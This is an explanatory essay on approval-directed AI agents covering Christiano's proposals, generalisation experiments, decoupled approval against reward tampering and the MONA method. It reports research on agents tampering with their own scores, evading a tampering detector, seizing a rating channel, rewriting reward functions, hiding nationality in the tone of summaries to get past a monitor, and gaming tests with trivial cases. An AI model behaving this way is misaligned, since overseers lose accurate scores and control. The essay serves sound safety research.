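A high average accuracy can hide such faults. A predictor that was right about 99.999% of Arthur's actions would still be wrong ten times a day. Christiano found an extreme version of this problem in his Arbital proposal for considered judgement. He had planned to train the system on random questions, then realised that 99.999% of all possible questions are meaningless. A system could answer all of those correctly and still get wrong every question anyone would really ask. He changed the plan to train on questions the system expected to face. The review scheme does much the same by scoring actions that A proposes during its work, but faults that are rare in that work will also be rare in the scores.

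### What the operator can carry out

Reviewers also need time. At five minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 83 hours, a day's work for about ten people. In the abstract version of the design, Hugh could reflect for as long as the designer liked because the reflection was hypothetical, but producing ratings for training data requires real people to spend that time. Christiano pictured people interacting with existing AI systems for fairly short periods of about a week. If each review took 40 hours, the same ten people would finish two a day, and a random sample of two a day would include the one-in-100,000 fault about once every 130 years.

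A designer has to choose between many shallow ratings and a few deep ones. Christiano considered it a big open question whether even a week with AI assistants would inform a person enough to evaluate an AI system's decisions. A proposal could also distort its reader's judgement, which some researchers saw as reason enough to reject the approach.

The difficulty nearly disappears when the operator can watch the AI do the task and then score how well it went. Christiano calls such a score "direct feedback", a term that excludes ratings of proposals the operator has only read about. If Arthur is designing a menu card, Hugh can judge the card by looking at it, so no one has to explain why it is good. Christiano says the requirement for explanations is essentially trivial in this case.

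The operator can't judge a proposal by watching the results if they can't tell whether the task succeeded, if the results take years to appear, or if a trial would give the AI a chance to interfere with the evaluation. In those cases, the operator has to rely on the AI's explanation of its proposal. Christiano's scheme therefore needs systems that can explain an action nearly as well as they can choose it, which he acknowledged would be very difficult. For example, it is much easier to train a drone's controller on how well the drone flies than to train it to explain why a particular motor command is right.

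### A message from a simulation

A learner that acts as if someone will score it must also predict who will do the scoring. Christiano examined a strange consequence of this in Arbital's *Of simulations and inductive definitions*. His example is an agent that imitates its user, but he says the argument applies equally to approval-directed agents.

Suppose Arthur manages Hugh's computer and receives a message urging it to run a program, P. According to the message, P creates N copies of Arthur, each in Arthur's exact current state and reading the same message. For each copy, another program replaces Hugh and always chooses to run P. An attacker has already started P with small probability ε. The real Hugh would tell Arthur to discard the message. But a copy would correctly predict that the program replacing Hugh would choose to run P, and Arthur can't tell whether it is a copy.

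Let p be the probability that Arthur runs P. The chance that P is running, because of the attacker or because of Arthur, is

q = ε + p − εp

If P is running, N of the N + 1 agents in Arthur's position are copies. Suppose Arthur runs P with a probability equal to its probability of being a copy. Then p = qN / (N + 1), and solving the two equations gives

p = εN / (1 + εN)

If Arthur thinks there is one chance in 1,000 of an earlier attack, and P makes a million copies, p is 1,000 / 1,001, or 99.9%. Arthur reasoning this way about the possibility is enough, even if the attacker never ran any copies.

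Christiano lists several remedies. Designers could train Arthur on many computers, only one of them "real", and reward predictions that hold on the real one, though Arthur might learn to identify it by some other feature that an attacker could fake. They could also share corrections among a million similar agents. If each agent has a 1% chance of consulting a person, thousands will do so at once, and the answers can reach the others before the mistake spreads.

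Another remedy is a watchdog that alerts the user whenever there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that he would judge an action a critical failure. This would work even if the watchdog was almost certain that it was in a simulation, as long as it gave the real world slightly more than a one-in-a-million chance. About 20 coin flips' worth of evidence is enough for that, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Christiano's preferred remedy was to understand how a system reasons and build it so that it knows it may have copies but doesn't act differently because of them.

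He concluded that the problem probably wouldn't defeat the approach. He thought that even fairly weak reasoners would show it, so researchers would have good evidence long before such failures became catastrophic. Cohen and Hutter, of the University of California, Berkeley and Google DeepMind, later examined six arguments that advanced imitation learners might cause human extinction, and judged each one implausible. Most of these arguments involve a subroutine that takes over the learner for its own ends. Imitation is closely related to approval-direction, but their argument concerns agents that copy people, so it doesn't automatically cover an agent that searches for the action with the highest predicted rating.

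### From judgements people can make to those they can't

Even if Arthur predicts the right reviewer, its training covers only actions that reviewers can judge in the time they have. For other actions, its behaviour depends on how the predictor generalises. Researchers study this kind of generalisation on problems whose right answers they know, so unlike a designer working with V(a), they can measure how well a model generalises. In weak-to-strong experiments, they train a larger model on the unreliable answers of a small model, which stands in for the human. In easy-to-hard experiments, they train a model on correct answers to easy problems and test it on hard ones.

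*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) summarises the early weak-to-strong results, which began with Burns and colleagues in 2023. The larger model often did better than the small model that taught it, but not as well as it would have done if trained on correct answers.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes conflicting early results on whether training on easy problems helps with hard ones. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy problems did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard problems. Sun and colleagues found that a model trained to solve easy problems might not solve hard ones, but that a reward model trained on easy problems could still evaluate answers to hard ones. This was encouraging for approval-direction because Arthur's predictor is also an evaluator. But Ding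 and colleagues found that training worked best when the test problems were about as difficult as the training problems.

Kordi and colleagues suspected that human ideas of difficulty caused some of the confusion. They took six sets of problems in science, mathematics and general reasoning, and collected the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each set. They then used a formula from educational testing. If a model has ability θ and a problem has difficulty β, the probability of a correct answer is

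1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and one whose ability is a point higher is right 73% of the time. Having estimated every β, they divided each set into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They trained models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

Training helped most with the neighbouring groups and less as the gap in difficulty grew. When the gap was large enough, training sometimes left a model worse than no training. Neither easy nor hard problems produced consistent gains across the full range of difficulty.

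The measured difficulties also had little to do with what people find hard. The highest correlation Kordi and colleagues found was 0.56, between difficulty and answer length in one set of mathematics problems. In the same set, the correlation between difficulty and the number of reasoning steps was −0.08. If a designer trains Arthur on actions that Hugh finds easy to judge, some may therefore be easy for Arthur and others hard, and she can't rely on Hugh's sense of difficulty to work out where Arthur's predictions will start to fail.

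Later results are mixed. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on 802 easier planning tasks. Every method except plain fine-tuning on worked examples improved results on harder tasks of the same form. When the tasks came in a different representation, training helped very little and sometimes made results worse. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models practised mathematics under a teacher model's guidance. Students that practised only on primary-school problems, or only on extremely hard ones, generally did worse than students that practised on a mixture.

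These experiments used correct answers or competent teachers. Hugh's quick ratings contain mistakes, so the weak-to-strong work of Uzunoğlu and colleagues is more relevant. They trained a small network, called a trust function, to predict from the weak teacher's internal activity as it answered a question whether the answer was right. After training the network on questions with known answers, they used it on different questions, kept the teacher's answers that it rated most likely to be right, and trained a stronger student on those. The table shows the percentage of test questions that three of the students answered correctly.

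| Student and its teacher | Before training | Teacher's answers picked at random | Teacher's most trusted answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, taught by OLMo2-1B (general knowledge) | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, taught by Qwen3-0.6B (general knowledge) | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, taught by Qwen3-1.7B (mathematics) | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |

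Learning from correct answers raised the first student's score by 7.4 points. Unfiltered teaching achieved 12% of that gain, and filtered teaching achieved 96%. In five of the eight general-knowledge pairings, the filtered students were statistically indistinguishable from students that had learned from correct answers, and in one they were better. Filtering worked even though about 31% of the mathematics answers it kept were wrong.

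A trust function looks like a way around the errors in the million quick ratings, because if it could pick out the 5% that Hugh would reverse after a week, the designer could discard them. She would first need a fair number of week-long judgements to train it on, and it would have to work on actions that nobody had considered for a week. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that their networks worked well on new questions in the same format but worse when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. It isn't clear whether moving from actions Hugh can judge to actions he can't would be more like a change of question or a change of format.

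OLMo2-13B already answered 73.8% of the questions correctly before training, while its teacher answered only 43.1% correctly, so training may mainly have taught the student to use what it knew. That would be good news for approval-direction if large models already know a great deal about what people would think on reflection.

A weak supervisor may also do better if it criticises answers instead of giving verdicts on them. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises it. The critic only has to suggest a useful direction, which it can sometimes do even when it can't solve the problem or judge the result. The method improved results on difficult science questions and instruction-following tests, but its success depended heavily on filtering out poor criticism.

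### Asking a language model

When Christiano described a box that could judge any sentence about Hugh, the box was a convenient fiction. Now a programmer can give a language model the three messages to the late-paying client, describe Hugh, and ask how he would rate each one after a few hours' thought, and she will get three numbers. She doesn't have to define "Hugh" or "a few hours" in simpler terms, and she can upgrade the overseer by editing a sentence in the prompt.

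Christiano wrote in his Arbital essay on unsupervised learning that many AI researchers he had talked to about this prospect strongly expected future systems to learn human concepts and correctly follow instructions in plain language. He called this a very reasonable hypothesis but wasn't convinced that it was much more likely than not. He recommended planning on the assumption that designers could train systems only for tasks on which they could give feedback, without relying on how the systems represented concepts internally. Much of what the researchers expected has happened, since language models do understand such instructions. Christiano's doubt is still unresolved, because it was about cases where the human would err or couldn't give a label at all.

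A language model's usual training doesn't reward it for getting V(a) right. Developers first train it to predict text, which contains many more snap opinions than conclusions people reached after hours with all the facts. They then train it to give answers that raters prefer, and raters often judge quickly. When the programmer asks what Hugh would think on reflection, the model might predict his considered view or just his first impression in more thoughtful language, and on most messages the two would be the same.

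She could find out which it was by having Hugh record his first impression of each of 200 messages and then spend a few hours on each. Suppose he changes his mind about ten. A model that only predicts first impressions would match his final judgement on 190 messages, or 95%, and be wrong about the other ten. A model that got eight of those ten right, and nearly all the rest, would be giving her something close to the score Christiano wanted, at least for messages that Hugh can settle in an afternoon. For decisions that would take him years, she would have no final judgements to check the model against, and would have to trust that its accuracy carried over.

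## Whether the agent learns to interfere with its own scores

A designer who trains Arthur on real ratings has to record them somewhere, and a capable Arthur may be able to change the record. Training could then favour actions that raise the recorded scores, whether or not Hugh approves of those actions.

### Seizing the rating channel

A reader raised this problem in a 2014 comment on Christiano's original essay. Christiano had claimed that even the version of Arthur that learns from examples would make no effort to manipulate Hugh's judgements. The reader thought this version was a lot like AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its reward with unlimited computing power, except that it planned only one step ahead. Such an agent wouldn't spend months trying to gain control of its rewards, but it would take control if it could do so in a single action. Arthur might learn that any action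 that seizes the terminal where Hugh enters ratings earns a rating of 1. Arthur might also find an argument that would give Hugh alien values as he read it and make him rate Arthur highly.

Christiano replied that Arthur and one-step AIXI make different comparisons. Suppose Arthur can either do nothing or take over the rating channel, and the two actions would get these ratings:

| Who controls the ratings | Rating of doing nothing | Rating of taking over |
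|---|---|---|
| Hugh | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Someone else, after a takeover | 0 | 1 |

One-step AIXI compares the reward it would receive after each action. If it does nothing, Hugh gives it 0.8. If it takes over, it gets 1, so it takes over. Arthur instead rates both actions using the same belief about who will control the ratings. If p is the probability it gives to a takeover, the expected ratings are

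doing nothing: 0.8(1 − p)

taking over: 0.1(1 − p) + p

At p = 0.01, these come to 0.79 and 0.11, so Arthur does nothing. Taking over has the higher expected rating only when p is above about 0.41.

Arthur therefore has no incentive to attempt a takeover if it doesn't expect one. But if Arthur came to believe that p was 0.9, a takeover would have an expected rating of 0.91, against 0.08 for the alternative. Arthur would then take over, and its belief would prove correct. Christiano accepted that such a self-fulfilling prophecy could give Arthur an incentive to take over, and said it was hard to know what would happen in practice. He thought the main vulnerability was to outsiders, who might displace Hugh and then approve of whatever had helped them do it.

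He relied more on two other protections. The first is to make each action too small to contain a full takeover. The reader had already questioned what counts as one step, because a single command could launch a network attack that disconnects the terminal and then seizes it, however long that takes. The second is to define approval as the rating Hugh would give an action if Arthur didn't take it, so that the action can't affect its own rating.

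### Rating one action and taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training algorithm in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). They wanted to know how an agent could learn a task when it could influence every channel through which people described that task.

They formalise the problem as a corrupt-feedback Markov decision process. In state s, the agent takes an action a and asks its supervisor about an action k, called the query. The supervisor's true rating of k is δ(s, k). Meanwhile, a changes the state to s′, and the agent receives the rating

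d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k))

where c, the corruption function, describes what happens to the rating on its way to the agent. If nothing interferes, c leaves the rating unchanged. No algorithm can cope with every possible c. If c replaced every rating with 7, for example, the agent would learn nothing about what the supervisor wanted. The proof therefore covers only corruption that adds an amount that depends on the new state and not on the query:

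d̃ = δ(s, k) + c_s′

Like Arthur, the agent maximises each rating separately. In ordinary approval training, the agent always receives a rating of the action it has just taken, so k = a. It learns to prefer the action with the highest value of

δ(s, a) + E[c_s′ | s, a]

If an action adds enough to the recorded score, the agent learns to take it even if the supervisor rates it lowest.

Decoupled approval separates the action from the query:

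1. In state s, the agent draws a and k independently from its policy π_θ, which gives the probability of each action and has adjustable parameters θ.
2. It takes action a.
3. It receives the rating d̃ of k, which a may have corrupted.
4. It updates its parameters using only the query:

θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇_θ log π_θ(k | s)

Here α is the step size, and the gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(k | s) is the direction in which changing θ makes k more likely. A high rating therefore makes the agent more likely to choose k in future. The rating does not reinforce the action a, even if a inflated it.

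The added corruption cancels on average. Averaging the update over many draws of a and k gives

E[d̃ ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last term is a product of two averages because the corruption depends on a, and the agent drew k independently of a. The second of those averages is zero, since the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σₖ π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = ∇ Σₖ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

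Only the first term is left, and that is the average update the agent would make from true ratings.

Suppose Arthur can send the reminder, which Hugh rates 0.9, or edit the ratings file, which Hugh rates 0.1. Editing the file adds 5 to whatever rating arrives next. At this stage of training, Arthur edits the file 20% of the time, so under decoupling the average rating rises by 0.2 × 5 = 1.

| Action rated | Average recorded rating, ordinary approval | Average recorded rating, decoupled approval |
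|---|---|---|
| Send the reminder | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Edit the file | 5.1 | 1.1 |

With decoupling, the reminder stays 0.8 ahead, as it does in Hugh's true ratings. Christiano used a similar example in 2014. If one action makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but he always rates a second action 0.1 higher than the first, Arthur takes the second.

The cancellation holds only on average. If Arthur edits the file and happens to ask about doing so, it receives 5.1, and that update pushes it the wrong way. Large corruptions therefore add noise to the training even when they don't change its average direction.

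The agent could get the same protection more simply by describing each action to the supervisor and waiting for a score before acting. Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical because a person would have to be present at every step. With decoupling, the supervisor can rate the queries later. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared drafts of the work, they described decoupled approval as closely related to approval-direction and to counterfactual oracles, question-answering systems trained only on answers no supervisor has read. One reader welcomed the approach but was somewhat nervous about relying on a handwritten model of what makes feedback reliable.

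### How the incentive can return

Uesato and colleagues also built a version for Q-learning, a method in which the agent estimates each action's score and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They found that drawing the action and the query separately wasn't enough.

They demonstrated this with two actions. The supervisor rated the first 1 and the second 0, but taking the second added 10 to the recorded score. The agent drew its action and its query independently at each moment, but its policy changed over training. When the policy favoured the corrupting action, the agent was more likely both to take that action and to ask about it, so queries about it tended to coincide with inflated scores. The changing policy was a confounder, a common cause that made the two otherwise independent draws correlated.

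The remedy is to make larger updates for queries the agent seldom asks, so that each action's estimate changes at the same average rate. The researchers ran each version 100 times from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which the agent preferred the right action on more than 80% of steps.

| Training method | Runs that mostly preferred the right action |
|---|---|
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 0% |
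| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 15% |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, with correction | 98% |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradients | 0% |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 95% |

The policy-gradient agent, which uses the kind of update in the derivation above, failed when its starting estimates were so unfavourable that it hardly ever tried the right action. In 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and four actions each, the decoupled policy-gradient agent always earned more than 80% of what its approver could earn, while ordinary approval with policy gradients reached that level in 35% of the problems.

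### The Unlock Door experiment

The main test used REALab, a simulated 3D environment the team had built to study tampering. REALab keeps the recorded score inside the simulated world, so the agent can alter it. In the Unlock Door task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door and reach a large apple worth 10 points. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

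The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded score ever differed from the true one by more than 10. They averaged their results over 2 seeds (training runs that start from different random numbers) and 5,000 evaluation episodes. The return is the average number of points the agent really earned.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
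| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, with correction | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The reference agent learned from true rewards, which it couldn't alter, so it had nothing to gain from changing the recorded score. It still did so in 6% of episodes. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

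Decoupling cut tampering from 18% to 6% with policy gradients and from 26% to 12% with Q-learning. Both drops are larger than the variation between seeds, which was under 3 percentage points for these agents. The difference in return between 13.4 and 13.7 is too small to mean much, because returns varied by up to a point between seeds.

Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning appeared without decoupling. The ordinary approval agents altered the score when they could do so on their way to the apples, but they made no special effort to create such opportunities. The reader in 2014 had expected a one-step agent to behave this way. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the short horizon, because the approval agents also received better guidance about which actions led to apples.

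The detector was a neural network trained to recognise tampering. When tested on a standard agent that wasn't used in its training, it caught every episode with tampering. The researchers then trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode if the detector's estimated probability of tampering was above 50%. The new agent learned to evade the detector, and in 46% of episodes it altered the score without being stopped. Because the tampering disappeared from the detector's reports, a developer might have concluded that the penalty had worked. The researchers suggest combining detection with decoupling, so that the agent at least gains nothing from tampering that the detector misses.

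In Unlock Door, the approver did not try to penalize tampering. In another task, Seek-Avoid, the team used an approver trained to avoid tampering. Standard reinforcement learning agents tampered in 68% of Seek-Avoid episodes, while every approval agent tampered in only 1% to 3%, with or without decoupling. An overseer who objects to tampering may therefore be enough to keep it rare in some environments. The researchers weren't sure whether the disapproval had removed the incentive to tamper or had only made tampering harder for the agents to discover.

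### Corruption that depends on the question

The proof doesn't cover an action that inflates its own rating more than the ratings of other actions. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising and think their assumption is too strong for many real situations.

Suppose editing the file adds 5 only to ratings of "edit the file". If Arthur edits with probability p, the average recorded ratings under decoupling are 0.9 for the reminder and 0.1 + 5p for editing. Editing comes out ahead when

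p > 0.16

Training makes Arthur edit less often below that value and more often above it, where the extra editing raises the recorded rating of editing further. In Christiano's self-fulfilling takeover, Arthur must likewise cross a threshold before the incentive exists. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling could still work if the agent rarely chose self-aggrandising actions to begin with, but they left this for later research.

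Influence over a person is probably of this kind. The paper opens with an assistant that gradually makes its user easier to satisfy. If flattery gave Hugh a taste for flattery, he would raise his ratings of flattering messages more than his ratings of blunt ones. Decoupling would still prevent each flattering message from getting credit for its own rating. But the changed Hugh would give higher ratings to later queries about flattery, and the proof doesn't guarantee what Arthur would then learn.

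The experiment also had a better supervisor than Hugh. The ratings came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true reward, so it could rate actions by whether they led to apples. It was available at each of about 100 million steps. A person who needed one second per rating would have to work for more than three years without a break. The researchers point out that other approval-based methods had learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those results didn't involve decoupling. They also warn that decoupling makes a human supervisor's work harder, because she has to imagine the results of actions that the agent never took. A further difficulty is that nobody can supply Hugh's ideal ratings.

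### Work since 2020

Experiments still find that agents can learn to interfere with their own scores. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), agents in a small grid world solved their task in 20 of 20 runs, but in only 4 of 20 when they could also act on their own reward signal. By the end of training they used this option on 7.9% of steps, less often than an agent acting at random would have, so the clearest evidence of harm is the drop in solved runs. Language models can behave similarly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models trained on increasingly gameable tasks sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward functions. They did so in under 1% of cases, after artificial training, but further training against such behaviour didn't eliminate it. Neither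 experiment tested decoupled approval.

Evidence for decoupling as a remedy has grown more slowly. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes decoupling as a particularly pure form of feedback on individual steps, but says experiments had not yet confirmed that such feedback protects against tampering. *MONA* (2025) tested a related idea on language models, in which a frozen agent continued from each action and the final result became that action's rating. The trained model learned to exploit the frozen agent, and multi-step reward hacking returned.

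*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) also gives the agent its score before it carries out an action, but uses the agent's own prediction of its future reward in place of a human rating. The aim is to stop agents from resisting changes to their goals. The agent can refuse any update without penalty. Its score for an action is the reward it would expect if it refused updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them.

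Suppose an agent is crossing a grid towards a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. Going straight there while refusing requests is worth 0.9, and making a detour to disable the requests is worth 0.8. Under Hudson's rule, the agent scores highest by going straight and accepting any request, which earns 0.9 plus the bonus. It gains nothing by disabling the requests and gains slightly by obeying them. The method worked in simple grid worlds. Hudson tested it on language models only through instructions in the prompt, which greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down.

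An agent with no incentive to interfere may still do damage by accident. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats decoupled approval as one case of a general method of scoring actions that ignores any effect an action has through a protected part of the world. In Uesato and colleagues' work, the protected part is whatever produces the recorded rating. The paper points out that the method makes an agent safe only if the protected part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it.

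They tested this on simulated systems that recommended articles to ten types of user. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, so a system could earn more clicks by making their tastes more predictable. Removing this incentive slowed the change in tastes with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, because even ordinary good recommendations shifted tastes. Arthur could change Hugh in the same way. If Hugh reads hundreds of competent, slightly formal letters, he may come to prefer formal letters, even though training never rewarded Arthur for changing his taste.

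## Scoring steps by foresight instead of by results

Decoupled approval protects the record of Hugh's ratings, but it doesn't help if the record is accurate and Arthur arranged things several steps earlier so that poor work would earn a good score. In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a training method for this problem, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Their paper, *MONA*, cites approval-directed agents as a similar conceptual target and turns the idea into something researchers can train and test.

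Reward hacking means earning a high score through behaviour the designer wouldn't want. A single-step hack needs only one bad action, while a multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which would earn the high score alone. Multi-step hacks are usually harder to catch, because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one and because training can find long plans that no human understands. Most work on better oversight tries to widen the range of strategies that people can evaluate, whereas MONA is meant to keep the agent within the existing range.

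### Two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose

action = argmaxₐ { r(s, a) + E[later rewards] }

where s is the present situation and r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in it. MONA trains the agent to choose

action = argmaxₐ { r(s, a) + F(s, a) }

F is foresight approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made before anyone sees the results. The optimisation is myopic because an action gets no credit for later rewards, so any concern for the future has to come from F. If r is zero, this is Arthur's rule with an actual rating in place of V(a). The overseer doesn't have to forecast a number of points. Filan (2025), who interviewed the MONA researcher David Lindner, describes the target as a human's sense of whether actions are generally good.

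Suppose Hugh wants a catalogue for the studio. Arthur first writes a checklist of what a good catalogue should contain, and Hugh rates the checklist. Arthur then writes the catalogue, and an assistant marks it against the checklist. Arthur could write either of two checklists, and Hugh doesn't notice that one of them is much too easy.

| Checklist | Hugh's rating of the checklist | Mark the catalogue would get | Total |
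|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve demanding points | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Twelve easy points | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

Ordinary training rewards the total, so Arthur learns to write easy checklists. Under MONA, both checklists earn 0.80, so training doesn't push Arthur towards either, even if Hugh never detects the trick. Arthur keeps writing whichever kind it tended to write before.

The paper proves a theorem about what each kind of agent has an incentive to control, meaning what it could set directly to score higher. The proof traces the paths of arrows from an agent's action to its reward, as Everitt and colleagues did to analyse reward tampering. In ordinary training, the present action affects every later situation and all the later rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control all of those situations and rewards. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the situation its action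 immediately produces, the immediate reward and the foresight approval, because the paths go no further.

Arthur's actions can still affect Hugh's foresight approval, so Arthur can gain by misleading Hugh about the step he is rating. If Arthur introduced the easy checklist with a persuasive paragraph and Hugh raised his rating to 0.85, MONA would favour the easy checklist too. MONA only removes the benefit of arranging things today so that Hugh gives a high rating next week.

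The theorem concerns incentives and doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave. A short-sighted agent might take the first step of a hack for some unrelated reason and then find the rest within reach. Looking further ahead also doesn't always earn more. In a small decision problem from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Because of results like this, the researchers couldn't prove that myopia rules out a whole class of hacks. They argue that stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one, because long plans that look good but are bad are hard to find by accident.

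A myopic agent can be very capable if the approval it receives is good. Suppose F is the total reward that an expert would expect to earn by taking over after Arthur's action. Arthur always takes the action with the highest total, and the expert's action is always among the options. Arthur therefore earns at least as much as the expert on average, whereas a perfect imitator would earn exactly as much. If the expert plays optimally, Arthur does too.

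### Trivial tests and a blocked camera

The main experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on short programming problems. The model first wrote ten tests for each problem. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote the code, and its score depended mostly on the share of its own tests that the code passed. The researchers ran each training method with ten random seeds and used the same scoring for both. Ordinary training also counted the score for the code as credit for writing the tests, but MONA didn't.

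After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the agent's code returned its input unchanged. A small penalty for long code gave the agent a reason to leave out even the sorting command. Later the agent settled on code that returned a constant. Its measured score was high, but it did badly on a held-out set of good tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured score but did much better on the held-out tests.

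Both methods scored every step, so step-by-step scoring alone didn't prevent the hack when later scores still counted. Agents under both methods tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

The set-up was artificial in one respect. The model was already so good at these problems that training could barely improve it, so the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They think this affected what the agents tried. Without the instruction, ordinary training still produced the hack, but the MONA agent learned nothing new.

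In another two-step task, ordinary training produced agents whose loan decisions depended on applicants' nationality, even though a monitor penalised any mention of it. MONA agents' decisions did not depend on nationality. A further experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never produced the stable collusion the researchers had expected.

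An experiment on longer plans used a toy world, a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can get around this by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole, and then pushing in the first. If the intended route took 10 steps, the agent would earn 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If the hack took 25, it would earn 2 − 0.25 = 1.75.

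The researchers varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps whose scores count towards an action. They based foresight approval on the expected future score of an agent that pushed in one box and stopped. With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon did what the designers wanted. As the horizon grew, more agents learned to block the camera.

Adding random noise to the approval, to imitate an unreliable overseer, made the most short-sighted agents fail at the task more often. A somewhat longer horizon made up for this, and even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking. Without foresight approval, agents needed a longer horizon to finish the task, though they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval did.

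In a version where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe because the hack took longer. A designer could use this to choose a horizon only if she knew the length of the shortest hack. In practice she wouldn't know this, so the researchers advise a cautious guess.

To test whether MONA worked only by keeping agents from finding the hack, the researchers started training with an agent that already hacked every time. MONA trained it to stop hacking and to push in one box instead. This took about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task, which is good evidence that the method changes what training rewards, at least in an environment this simple.

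### When the rating depends on what followed

Multi-step hacking came back when a step was scored by the result a frozen agent got when it finished the task from there, a method related to decoupled approval. A designer may be drawn to this method because an overseer's foresight is often poor and the result is more objective. The hacking came back even though the frozen agent never learns, so Arthur can't coordinate with a later version of itself.

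The MONA researchers tried it in the loan task, where the trained agent wrote a summary of each application and a frozen model decided from the summary alone. The scoring favoured one nationality. The trained agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed. The hack worked even though each step was rewarded only with its own rating.

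The hack returned because a gloomier tone earned a high rating through its effect on the result, in a way the overseer didn't see. No overseer had to think that the tone made a summary better. Foresight approval protects against such hacks only if it depends on how good the step looks to the overseer and not at all on what followed. Christiano's procedure with two learners already meets this condition, because the system never carries out the proposals that the operator scores. His 2014 essay, however, included hindsight among the aids that might improve the hypothetical Hugh's judgement, and MONA's result is a reason to be careful with it.

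The paper arranges possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe. Applied to Hugh and Arthur, they are:

| How Hugh arrives at his rating | What Arthur can gain from |
|---|---|
| He imagines finishing the task himself and asks whether the step would help | Steps that fit a plan Hugh could carry out |
| He predicts how useful the step will be to Arthur, without seeing what Arthur does next | Steps whose usefulness Hugh can see |
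| He asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Steps the forecaster expects to score well, for whatever reason |
| He finishes the task himself, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the result | Steps that nudge Hugh into completing a hack unawares |
| Arthur finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Arthur finishes the task in the real world | Any hack that ordinary training would reward |

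The researchers expect the second row to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The first row is safer but rules out any plan that Hugh couldn't complete himself. The frozen decision-maker belongs in the fourth row.

The danger in the third row is less obvious. If Hugh opens a prediction market on the mark the catalogue will get, a trader who notices that the checklist is easy will bet on a high mark. Hugh sees only the price, so he will rate the checklist highly because of the very fault that should have made him reject it. The market is better than Hugh at predicting the mark, but it doesn't test whether a high mark means the catalogue is good.

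The approval in the grid world came from an exact calculation, which no real overseer could supply. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced it with learned approval, training one simple classifier to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and using the difference between their outputs as the rating. The first two rows below come from data that the MONA researchers released, and the third is Heath's best run.

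| Training | Episodes with hacking | Episodes with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
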